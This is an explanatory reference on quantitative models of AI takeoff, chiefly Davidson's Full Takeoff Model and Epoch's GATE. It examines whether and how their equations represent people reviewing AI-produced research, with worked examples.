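# Human Review in Quantitative Models of AI Takeoff

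## What does a takeoff model calculate, and where could human review enter?

A takeoff model is a set of equations for projecting how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability, and each model sets its own start and end points. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, is an early example.

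Modellers typically start from the stock of computing power (compute), the number of human researchers, the share of AI research and development (AI R&D) that machines can do, and some measure of how quickly good ideas run out. They usually calculate a curve of AI progress by date. The curve shows how long takeoff lasts, or the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. Some models calculate only whether progress keeps accelerating or fades.

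Human review means people checking, approving or rejecting AI-produced code, experiments, results or models before anyone uses them, which takes people and time. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's account of AI use inside Anthropic, reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code through. How much such a bottleneck slows a projected takeoff, if at all, depends on whether the model's equations include reviewers and where.

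### The feedback loop and its equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at R&D enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Four frictions slow this loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Human review is not listed separately, but it could count as a hard-to-automate task or as a process that takes time.

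Several recent models write the loop as a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Research effort drives progress, but each further advance takes more effort. The central equation, in the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By one simple yardstick, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, algorithmic progress cut the requirement 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
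- L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, at most 1 in Ord's version, captures researchers stepping on each other's toes. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at once only double the pace.
- β, greater than zero, captures ideas getting harder to find.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles that efficiency can do as much as if it had doubled its chips.

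Suppose first that the number of researchers never changes. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), and this falls as A rises. To keep it steady, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as L. That ratio is r, the returns to research: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as labour does.)

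Now let AI do the research. With a fixed stock of compute C, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers running on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). The growth rate now rises with A whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever r exceeds 1. Each doubling of research effort then buys more than one doubling of efficiency, which more than supplies the next doubling of effort. Because hardware stays fixed throughout, this accelerating case is a software intelligence explosion.

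A calculation made for this reference, with invented numbers, shows how the threshold works. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. With the same β and a λ of 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

Mathematically, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation can fit part of the path well and then fail near some limit. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, but from here on this report uses it for λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ > β, although the two numbers differ.

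The model depends heavily on the step from L to CA, which is most natural when software gains let a developer run more copies of the same AI. If the gains instead make each system more capable, the modeller has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The step also assumes, as Ord points out, that there is only AI labour, which removes any human reviewer from the equation.

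### Combining people with machines

Keeping people in the equation requires a formula for combining two inputs. The usual choice is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which one parameter sets how easily one input replaces another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives it as

Y = [α K^ρ + (1−α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

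In that formula, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is AI research labour, and α is the weight on K, roughly the share of tasks that K performs. K could equally be the amount of AI work that people can check, since the algebra doesn't require it to be compute.

The most important parameter is ρ. When ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. When ρ is 0, adding more of one input always increases Y, without limit. When ρ is below 0, Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) times K, however large L becomes.

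In this example, K stands for reviewers and is fixed at 1, α is 0.5, and AI labour starts at 1 and grows. The values below, calculated for this reference from the formula, show the pace as a multiple of the starting pace.

| ρ | AI labour × 10 | AI labour × 100 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

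With ten times the AI labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two, but with unlimited labour one row stops at 2 and another at 32. Early experience with AI assistance is therefore weak evidence about which row describes the world. Forethought similarly objects to economists' estimates of ρ, which often come from settings where the ratio of the two inputs varied only about twofold. It calls extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude "heroic".

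Amdahl's law is an older rule from computing: the part of a process that is not sped up caps the speed-up of the whole. If a share p of the time goes to a part that becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / [(1−p) + p/s]

For example, a job might take ten hours, five for writing code and five for checking it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the writing takes half an hour and the whole job takes 5.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8. If the writing took no time, the job would still take five hours, a speed-up of 2.

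Those numbers match the bottom row of the table exactly, because Amdahl's law is a special case of the CES function. Setting ρ = −1, K = 1, L = s and α = 1−p gives [(1−p) + p/s]^(−1), which is Amdahl's formula. The case ρ = −1 therefore describes work in which the steps happen in sequence, so their times add up, and every piece of code needs as much checking as before. Values between −1 and 0 suit a lab that can reorganise its work to need less checking per result. As ρ falls far below −1, the speed of progress comes to depend only on the scarcer input.

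Researchers have begun to apply the law to people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a framework for human effort in AI-assisted work, treats the novel part of a task as the part that cannot go faster. But the simple version of the law assumes that the number of people on the slow part stays the same. This matters for review because programmers who no longer write code can check it instead. Anthropic expects them to do so once AI-written code is as good as human code.

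*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and lets staff move to wherever they add most. If a tenth of the tasks are human-only and ρ is −1, Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speed-up, while Tadepalli's formula allows a hundredfold (calculated for this reference), because ten times as many people now work on the remaining tenth. The hundredfold figure is generous, since not every programmer makes a good reviewer of every result.

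Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in the growth law with a CES combination of labour and experiments. A modeller could combine labour with review capacity in the same way. If review capacity then stayed fixed and ρ were below 0, the combined input would level off no matter how much AI labour was added. The growth rate would fall over time, as it does with a constant workforce, even with r above 1.

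### Review capacity and review delay

Human review can slow a process through limited capacity or through delay, and the two have different remedies. Review capacity is how much AI work people can check per unit of time. Review delay is the minimum calendar time that checking adds to each round of improvement.

If a lab has 50 reviewers who each clear 20 changes a day, its review capacity is 1,000 changes a day. If the lab also requires every change to wait two days before approval, hiring 50 more reviewers would double the capacity without shortening the delay.

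A shortage of review capacity is easy to confuse with a fixed delay, because both make changes wait. If AI systems submit 1,200 changes a day to this lab, which can review 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day, and after ten days a new change waits two extra days in the queue. More reviewers would clear that backlog, but they would not shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a month.

Review capacity enters the equations as an input alongside AI labour, while a review delay changes the timing. Ord writes one version as dA/dt(t) = f(A(t−T)), so progress at time t depends on how good AI was at time t−T. T is the generation time, or how long one full round of AI improving AI takes, and a review delay would be part of it. The delay matters only where the next round needs the approved result. A lab that can do other work while it waits loses less.

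### Which checks count as review

Much checking can be done without a person. For example, Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to speed the code up as much as it can without failing any of the original tests for correctness. People set the goal and the checks in advance. Claude then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and no one has to approve each attempt.

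A takeoff model should count this kind of testing as compute or AI labour. It gets cheaper and faster as AI improves, so it does not limit the loop to human speed. The same is true of AI code review, which is not human review, although it can in effect raise review capacity by catching faults before people have to. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they can merge. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that such a reviewer would have spotted about one in three of them.

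Human review here means that work has to wait for a person's decision. A researcher who must approve a training run before it starts counts as a reviewer. An auditor doesn't count if they read the logs a month later, when the new model is already in use, even if the audit is useful.

### Four ways to treat review, and a test for each

A model can treat human review as a rate-limiting input, a cost, or an optional step, or it can leave review out. An input is rate-limiting if its scarcity sets the pace of the whole process, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. A reader can classify a model by asking which equation or parameter would change if the number of reviewers were halved.

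| Treatment | Where review appears | What happens with half the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limiting input | A separate input that AI labour cannot replace | The pace drops, and more AI labour cannot restore it |
| Cost | A charge on money, compute or staff time | A budget or productivity term changes; more spending or more AI labour can make up any loss |
| Optional step | A switch, scenario or decision rule | The result changes only where someone chose to review |
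| Absent | Nowhere | No equation or parameter changes |

The first two rows can look alike in a single year's figures but lead to very different takeoffs. If checking takes up a constant tenth of all research labour, human or AI, the growth law has 0.9L in place of L. With λ at 0.6, the pace is about 6% lower at every level of technology (a calculation for this reference), but r is unchanged, so progress that would have accelerated still does. A rate-limiting input may have no noticeable effect at first, but its effect grows as AI labour grows relative to the human labour checking it, and it can eventually stop the acceleration.

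Halving the number of reviewers does not detect a pure delay, because a required two-day review takes two days however many reviewers there are. To test for a delay, a modeller can instead double the minimum review time. If the whole loop slows and extra AI labour cannot make up for it, review is limiting the rate here too.

Some models include human review only as an unspecified part of a broader parameter, which counts as indirect treatment. Tadepalli's human-only tasks, for example, could include approving experiments. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a shortage of human labour where AI can help with only some parts of research. Their example is a lack of "taste", meaning judgement about what is worth doing. Halving the number of reviewers would change such a parameter, but nobody can say by how much without first deciding what share of the parameter is review.

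A model that represents review indirectly can also mispredict how review will change. In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share shrinks as technology improves. This suits checks that AI cannot yet do well, but not approvals that a law or company policy reserves for a person, because those stay with a person however good the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues note that people may keep doing R&D because of regulation or slow adoption, even when AI could do it as well and as cheaply.

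Review can also be implicit in past data. Modellers often estimate the returns to research from years in which people did nearly all the checking, so the measured pace already includes the time checking took. When the model then replaces human labour with AI labour, checking speeds up along with everything else, which is an assumption about review even if the word never appears. Classifying review as "absent" from a model therefore requires reading its equations, parameter list and stated limitations together, because a search for the word "review" can miss such assumptions.

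## How does Davidson's compute-centric model treat human review?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has no term for human review. In the model, people slow takeoff only because AI cannot yet do some of their tasks, and this effect ends once AI can do every task. Davidson presented the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a web page where anyone can change the parameters and rerun the model.

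In Davidson's model, takeoff runs from the date when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the date when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all of these tasks as well as a professional.

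### From training compute to automated research

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of tasks. With 2020 algorithms, that means 10^36 floating-point operations instead of 10^32. He considers any gap from 10 times to 100 million times plausible, because the evidence is indirect. Extrapolating from brain size and IQ suggests a gap of about 100 times, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 100,000 times.

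The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. It projects these quantities using three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists five inputs for each: capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and total factor productivity, a catch-all for how much the other inputs yield. The exception is software research, which uses physical compute for experiments instead of capital. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the next time step starts with, while labour and productivity change independently of the outputs.

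In each time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run, looks up the share of tasks that AI can now do, and assigns those tasks to AI if there is enough compute to run it. The people who did them move immediately to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, output at least doubles, because the same people now concentrate on the other half. Output rises further if AI does far more of its half than people ever did, up to a ceiling that depends on ρ. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight.

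Faster research then improves software and hardware, which makes the next training run larger. Automation also raises gross domestic product (GDP) and the money available for training. Spending speeds up when investors "wake up" to AI, which happens when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, human labour in software research grows by 25% a year rather than 20%, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software quality, which means r is above 1. He puts the chance of a temporary software intelligence explosion at about 65%.

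Human review is not one of the model's five inputs, and neither checking nor approval is among the further details Davidson lists, such as limits on spending, ceilings on software quality and a delay in producing new chips. Halving the number of people in software research would slow progress in the model at first, because people still do the unautomated tasks, but it would change almost nothing at 100% automation. By the test in the previous section, the model has no separate term for review and includes it indirectly only while checking is among the tasks that AI can't do.

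Davidson's estimates imply that people would leave most of the AI's work unchecked. He estimates that by the time anyone trains AGI, the world's compute could run about ten trillion copies of it. The model lets about a fifth of compute go to AI doing software research, a field that employed tens of thousands of people when he wrote. With 50,000 people, there would be 40 million AI workers for each person (this report's calculation). If every AI worker produced one result a day and people checked one result in a million, each person would have 40 to check every day.

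### What "readily" assumes

In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. This excludes AI that could do a task only after people had laboriously rebuilt the work around it.

This definition partly accounts for human review. Setting up a test suite or an approval procedure is a workflow change, so a task where that takes three years doesn't count yet. Reviewers' wages affect profitability, so a task also doesn't count if checking the AI's answers costs more than the AI saves.

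Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares a human trader with a trading algorithm. The human earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, while the algorithm brings in $140,000 and draws no salary. The bank should choose the algorithm, although the human is the better trader. Kannegieter concludes that "readily" refers to when AI is good enough to substitute profitably, which may come well before it matches people. By the same figures, the bank could spend up to $90,000 a year on someone to check the algorithm and still come out ahead (a calculation for this reference). The task would then count as automated even if checking it cost most of the trader's salary.

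The definition does leave out the extra checking that more output requires. It is based on whether adoption would be profitable, but the model then lets AI do thousands of times more of the task without adding any hours of review. A lab might well find it profitable to check ten AI-written changes a day without being able to check ten thousand.

Review is also one of the tasks that AI takes over. Davidson's examples of cognitive tasks include checking a maths proof. At 100% automation, AI can by definition do the checking as well as the work, and people keep reviewing only because of laws, company policies or distrust of AI. Davidson treats such barriers as limits on AI's impact, not on its capabilities. Capabilities takeoff, as he defines it, could still be fast even if regulation or safety concerns kept advanced AI out of use for decades.

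That separation works for a measure of what AI *could* do, but it fits the feedback loop less well, because AI speeds up research only when researchers use it. The model skips this step. If AI could take over a task after up to a year of preparation, the model counts the gain to research immediately.

### Takeoff with and without AI's help

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff with successively fuller versions of the calculation. A toy model in which only human investment drives progress covers the 10,000-fold gap in about 8 years. The Full Takeoff Model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 with it. A Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameter values, gives a median of about 3 years. This is lower partly because the median gap in those runs is about 2,000-fold, and partly because many runs assume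 that AI R&D is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The version in Epoch's description has a median of 3.6 years.

If people never approved anything AI produced, takeoff would take 12 years instead of 5 in the best-guess scenario. That seven-year difference is a rough upper bound on how much review could delay takeoff by blocking AI's contributions. The bound is loose because the 12-year run also removes AI from hardware research and from the wider economy, where it would have raised the money for training. A bottleneck in checking AI-written research code would not block AI's contributions in those two areas. A compulsory review before every large training run could push takeoff beyond 12 years, because it would also delay progress that people had made without AI.

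Davidson uses another toy model to explain why automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster. Let x be the share of tasks that people still do, which falls from 1 to 0 as AI improves. Without automation, x falls at a constant speed of 1. With automation, people move to the remaining tasks, and the speed becomes 1/x. Going from 20% to 100% automation then takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8.

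It is easy to add a minimum amount of human checking to this toy model. If people must always do at least a tenth of the work because they have to check the rest, the speed stops rising at 10 and takeoff lasts 0.325 units, less than 2% longer than with no minimum. If they must do at least half, the speed stops rising at 2 and takeoff lasts 0.445 units, 39% longer than with no minimum. On a scale where takeoff without automation lasts 12 years, takeoff lasts 4.8 years with no minimum, 4.9 years with a minimum of a tenth and 6.7 years with a minimum of half (all calculations for this reference).

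The tenth makes so little difference because the limit takes effect only when AI can do more than 90% of tasks, just before Davidson's measure of takeoff ends. It would matter much more afterwards. Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks, unless people deliberately slow down. Software was doubling roughly once a year from human effort, and he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. If progress were limited to 10 times its earlier speed, that doubling would take at least five weeks, and later ones would be no faster. Davidson does not include human checking among the possible obstacles he lists for this stage, which are that software may have become harder to improve, experiments may need too much compute, labs may have to repeat training runs of several months, and there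 may be too few chips to run enough AGIs.

### How Davidson allows for delays

Davidson acknowledges that the model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. He doesn't expect large lags in AI R&D because the work isn't customer-facing and so attracts fewer regulations and less distrust. Neither reason applies to a lag caused by the volume of work, such as the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic.

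Deployment lags can also shorten takeoff. They may be longer for weak AI than for strong AI, because strong AI could help people deploy it or push past their objections. To take invented numbers, if 20% automation reached actual use three years late and 100% automation one year late, the time between them would shrink by two years. Davidson partly allows for lags in a way that also shortens takeoff. If using AI for part of a job requires a lot of reorganisation, AI that can "readily" do 20% of tasks must already be fairly capable, so the gap to AGI is smaller.

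Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to arrive at his own probabilities. The figures below are years of takeoff.

| Percentile | Economy, Monte Carlo | Economy, Davidson | AI R&D, Monte Carlo | AI R&D, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Davidson made two adjustments that partly cancel out, so the medians hardly move but the range widens at both ends. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to cover lags in deploying AI in AI R&D, the time people need to move to new work, and chores such as gathering data. Thirty per cent of the median for the economy is about ten months (a calculation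 for this reference), which has to cover any allowance for human review as well as these other delays.

In this passage, Davidson writes that he includes only "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment" and leaves out unusual caution, such as holding back a system for more than six months because of catastrophic risks. He doesn't say how long standard testing takes or who does it, or mention anyone who has to approve AI's research. His allowance for testing is the same whether AI does a tenth of the research or nearly all of it, whereas a shortage of reviewers would get worse as AI's share grew.

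### Critics on delays and supervision

Before publication, an outside reviewer objected to this treatment of delays. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argued that a smaller gap cannot always stand in for a delay, even if both shorten takeoff, because the path of progress may look completely different. The reviewer's example was a software intelligence explosion, in which growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero. If that time never falls below some minimum, however short, progress can still become very fast but not infinite.

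The reviewer's logic holds in the delayed equation from the previous section, dA/dt(t) = f(A(t−T)). During any period of length T, progress depends only on levels of A from the previous period, which are already fixed and finite, so A is still finite when the period ends. A review that always takes at least a day is enough for this result. Its practical importance is less clear, since few people expect infinite growth. The reviewer rated the problem medium severity and asked Davidson either to argue that delays would approach zero or to include them in the model. The same reviewer thought takeoff might well be much faster than Davidson projected, because of algorithmic tricks the model can't represent.

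Kannegieter discusses human review more directly. One of the review's five arguments for longer timelines is that companies will hesitate to run AI without human supervisors wherever one serious error could bring lawsuits or lose customers' trust. AI would then make workers more productive without replacing them. People would keep doing safety-critical tasks long after AI had taken over clerical ones, which would lengthen the period between 20% and 100% automation. Kannegieter supports this with failures of 2023 models at abstract reasoning, but later models have made much of that evidence outdated. The liability argument doesn't depend on that evidence, although it applies more to hospitals and banks than to a lab's internal experiments, where a mistake usually wastes time and compute.

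### Parameters that could stand in for review

Someone who wants to add review to the Full Takeoff Model without rewriting it has a few candidates in the playground.

| Parameter and best guess | How it could represent review | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labour substitution in R&D (ρ = −0.5) | A lower value makes human tasks hold research back more | The drag ends when AI can do the last task |
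| R&D parallelisation penalty (0.7) | A lower value makes extra research effort count for less | It penalises human effort too, and sets no ceiling |
| Effective-compute gap (10,000-fold) | A wider gap puts more time between partial and full automation | With AGI's requirements fixed, AGI arrives earlier |
| Hardware adoption delay (1 year) | It is a true calendar delay | It applies only to new chips |

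Labour substitution is the part of Davidson's model that most closely matches limited review capacity. If AI does 90% of research tasks and the rest is checking that only people can do, research output can rise at most a thousandfold with ρ at −0.5. That is ten times the limit in Tadepalli's case, where ρ was −1. If none of the people whose work AI takes over switch to reviewing, the limit falls from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. These figures are this report's calculations from Davidson's formula. To keep the limit in place, a modeller would also have to stop automation short of 100%, which the model's basic set-up does not allow.

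The parallelisation penalty is the exponent that the previous section called λ. Davidson ranks it third among parameters by importance for takeoff speed, three places above the one for bottlenecks from unautomated tasks. At 0.7, ten times the research effort gives five times the pace, and at 0.1 it gives 1.26 times (calculations for this reference). When Kannegieter lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground, full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the difference was two or three years under faster settings.

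Kannegieter's reason for a lower value was that competing companies and countries duplicate work, which is unrelated to checking. Kokotajlo also questioned whether the penalty should apply to every kind of AI help. If AI automates the coding and the same researchers work twice as fast, the number working in parallel hasn't changed. This objection is also relevant to review, because researchers who work twice as fast give reviewers twice as much to check, even though they don't get in each other's way more than before.

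Widening the effective-compute gap to represent slow approvals would make the forecast date for AGI earlier, when slow approvals should delay it. If the requirements for AGI are fixed, a wider gap means that AI capable of 20% of tasks arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Takeoff therefore lasts longer, but AGI arrives earlier.

The playground has an explicit delay only for chips. This hardware delay covers the years between a chip's design and its commercial release, with a conservative value of 2.5 years for improvements that need a new factory. The playground has no similar delay between a software improvement and its use. A review delay would have to go between the output of the software-research function and the software level in the next time step.

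### New inputs, same structure

Davidson's original dates for full automation are outdated. The Monte Carlo median was 2043, or 2045 in the version that Epoch's description covers, and the playground's best guess was about 2040. The *Takeoff speeds update* of early 2025 put newer figures into the same model and got about 2030. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold assumed in the original playground. The update's author also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI R&D tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations. Faster compute growth alone moved full automation to late 2034, the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average over faster and slower scenarios.

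The model's structure is still in use, though its forecast dates have held up less well. Epoch AI's later GATE model also links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and models of a software intelligence explosion start from much the same research equation. The 2025 update changed the growth rates and the starting level of automation, and added a slowdown in spending, but it did not add a delay for review. In its central scenario, AI goes from being able to automate 20% of R&D at the end of 2026 to all of it by the end of 2028. The model's definition of "readily" allows a year for workflow changes, but the feedback loop leaves that year out. Including it would take up half of the time between those two points.

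## Does Epoch's GATE model include a cost of checking AI work?

Epoch AI's GATE model includes the costs of building chips, running AI and doing research, but not the cost of having people check what AI produces. Epoch released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025 to project how automation could change the world economy. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations.

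GATE uses the link in Davidson's model between training compute and the share of tasks AI can do, but applies it to all paid work. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

### From investment to automated tasks

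Investment buys chips and research. The equation for software research has the same form as the growth law introduced earlier, with money in place of researchers:

dS/dt = θ I^λ S^(1−φ)

S is software efficiency, I is yearly spending on software research, θ is a constant, and φ corresponds to the earlier β. Hardware efficiency follows a similar equation. The planner splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it.

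Training determines which tasks AI can do. With GATE's default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks until effective training compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks (a calculation for this reference), until AI can do all of them at about 10^36.5 operations. Letting AI run longer on a problem can replace some of the training, and is equivalent to at most a training run about 300 times larger.

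The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs at least 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. On any task i that AI can do, the number of people L_i and the number of digital workers N_i simply add up. A CES function then combines all tasks into effective labour, E:

E = [∫ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

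N_i is zero for tasks that AI can't do. The default ρ is −0.65, so a shortage of labour on those tasks holds back the whole economy. Output is

Y = A E^0.65 K^0.35

where K is capital other than compute and A is a constant. Part of Y pays for more chips and research, which closes the loop.

In GATE, AI labour appears in the output equation but not in the research equation, so AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion of the usual kind, because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year. Because AI does not write research code in this model, a shortage of people to check such code would not slow anything.

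### Which frictions could contain human review?

The table lists GATE's frictions, including three optional extensions that are off by default. The last column is this reference's assessment.

| Friction and default setting | What it slows | Could it stand for human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment costs for compute (rising with the fourth power) | Growth of the chip stock | No; they represent factories and supply chains |
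| Adjustment costs for other capital (quadratic) | Growth of buildings and machines | No |
| Depreciation (30% a year for chips, 6.5% for other capital) | Growth of both stocks | No |
| Diminishing returns to research (λ = 0.14) | Software and hardware progress | Partly, through a lower λ |
| Technical limits on software, hardware and heat | Late stages of progress | No |
| Compute needed to run AI | The number of digital workers | Only for checking by machines |
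| Complementarity between tasks (ρ = −0.65) | Output, while people still do some tasks | Yes, until AI can do the checking |
| A factor in fixed supply, such as land (off) | Output | Yes, as a fixed pool of reviewers |
| Optional: R&D wedge | Research investment | Yes, as a flat cost |
| Optional: no labour reallocation | Moves to tasks AI can't do | No, but it stops displaced workers from becoming reviewers |
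| Optional: investor uncertainty | Early investment in AI | No, but its settings can keep some tasks human |

Under GATE's adjustment costs for compute, if the world tries to add as many chips in one year as it already has, it pays ten times their ordinary price (calculated for this reference). Epoch bases the two-year timescale in this formula on how long chip factories take to build, about 1.6 to 2.2 years, so these costs are unrelated to approving AI's work.

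The research exponent λ is more relevant. Erdil and colleagues write that users can lower it to represent "human-centric R&D bottlenecks", which could include a shortage of reviewers. The default is already low because Epoch multiplies an estimate of 0.4 for research labour by 0.35, to reflect that doubling the budget buys only about 27% more labour. At a given level of efficiency, ten times the spending makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast (the 27% and 1.4 figures were calculated for this reference). Lowering λ further has the same drawbacks as in Davidson's model, since it sets no ceiling and slows human and AI research alike.

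The same adjustment makes the values of r inconsistent. Epoch AI's documentation lists a default r of 1.25 for software, but the paper's separate values for λ (0.14) and φ (0.32) give an r of about 0.44, because Epoch scaled down λ but not φ. Anyone who lowers λ to represent review would need to check first which r the simulation uses.

GATE's R&D wedge makes each dollar of research count as only a fraction of a dollar. Epoch introduced it because companies don't capture all the benefits of their research and so invest too little. According to Epoch AI's documentation, it also lowers what research actually achieves, which makes it resemble a tax. The default wedge of 8 could represent a lab spending $7 on review for every $1 of research. Software progress would then be about 25% slower for the same total budget (a calculation for this reference). The wedge stays the same as AI does more of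 the work, so it cannot represent reviewers falling behind.

GATE's fixed factor is meant to represent land and natural resources, but a modeller could treat it as a fixed number of qualified reviewers. Even at the strongest setting Epoch allows, halving that number would cut output by only 19% (calculated for this report), and more AI labour could make up the loss.

GATE counts checking by machines as compute. When AI runs for longer, it can produce many candidate solutions and select the best, which works especially well if software can verify them. Nothing in the equations, the parameter list or the stated limitations refers to people checking AI's work. By the test used earlier, GATE omits human review of AI R&D and includes review elsewhere in the economy only indirectly, as one of the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

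### A reviewer's job as a task

In *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, Epoch AI assumes that AI without a body can perfectly substitute for human labour in every task. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since many tasks would need robots.

Under this assumption, a reviewer's job lasts only until AI can do it, as in Davidson's model. Suppose one of the tasks is checking contracts. At first only people can do it, and a shortage of them limits output. By default, workers whose tasks AI has taken over can switch to checking contracts immediately and do it as well as anyone else. Once training compute passes the threshold for contract checking, digital workers can do it too. If a million of them work alongside 1,000 people, dismissing all the people reduces the amount of checking by about 0.1%.

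The assumption also fails for approvals that a law or company policy requires a person to give. Erdil and colleagues mention regulations that could restrict automating some occupations, such as lawyers and judges, but they leave these for future versions of GATE.

Another problem is that the CES function has a single ρ for every pair of tasks. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss how strange this is, and Benzell says he wouldn't know how to estimate how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Twice as much AI-written code needs more code checking, but no more checking of contracts. GATE cannot represent that link, so checking does not have to rise with the amount of AI work in the same field.

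### How far do the frictions lower growth?

With default settings, GATE projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which Potlogea and Ho define as more than 30% a year, requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. They call the default results far too aggressive to be plausible and consider that 2027 figure extremely unlikely.

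They then turned on all three optional frictions at once, setting the R&D wedge to 10, stopping workers from changing tasks, and having investors assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. With the wedge and the uncertainty alone, initial investment in AI fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, far more than the world was actually investing.

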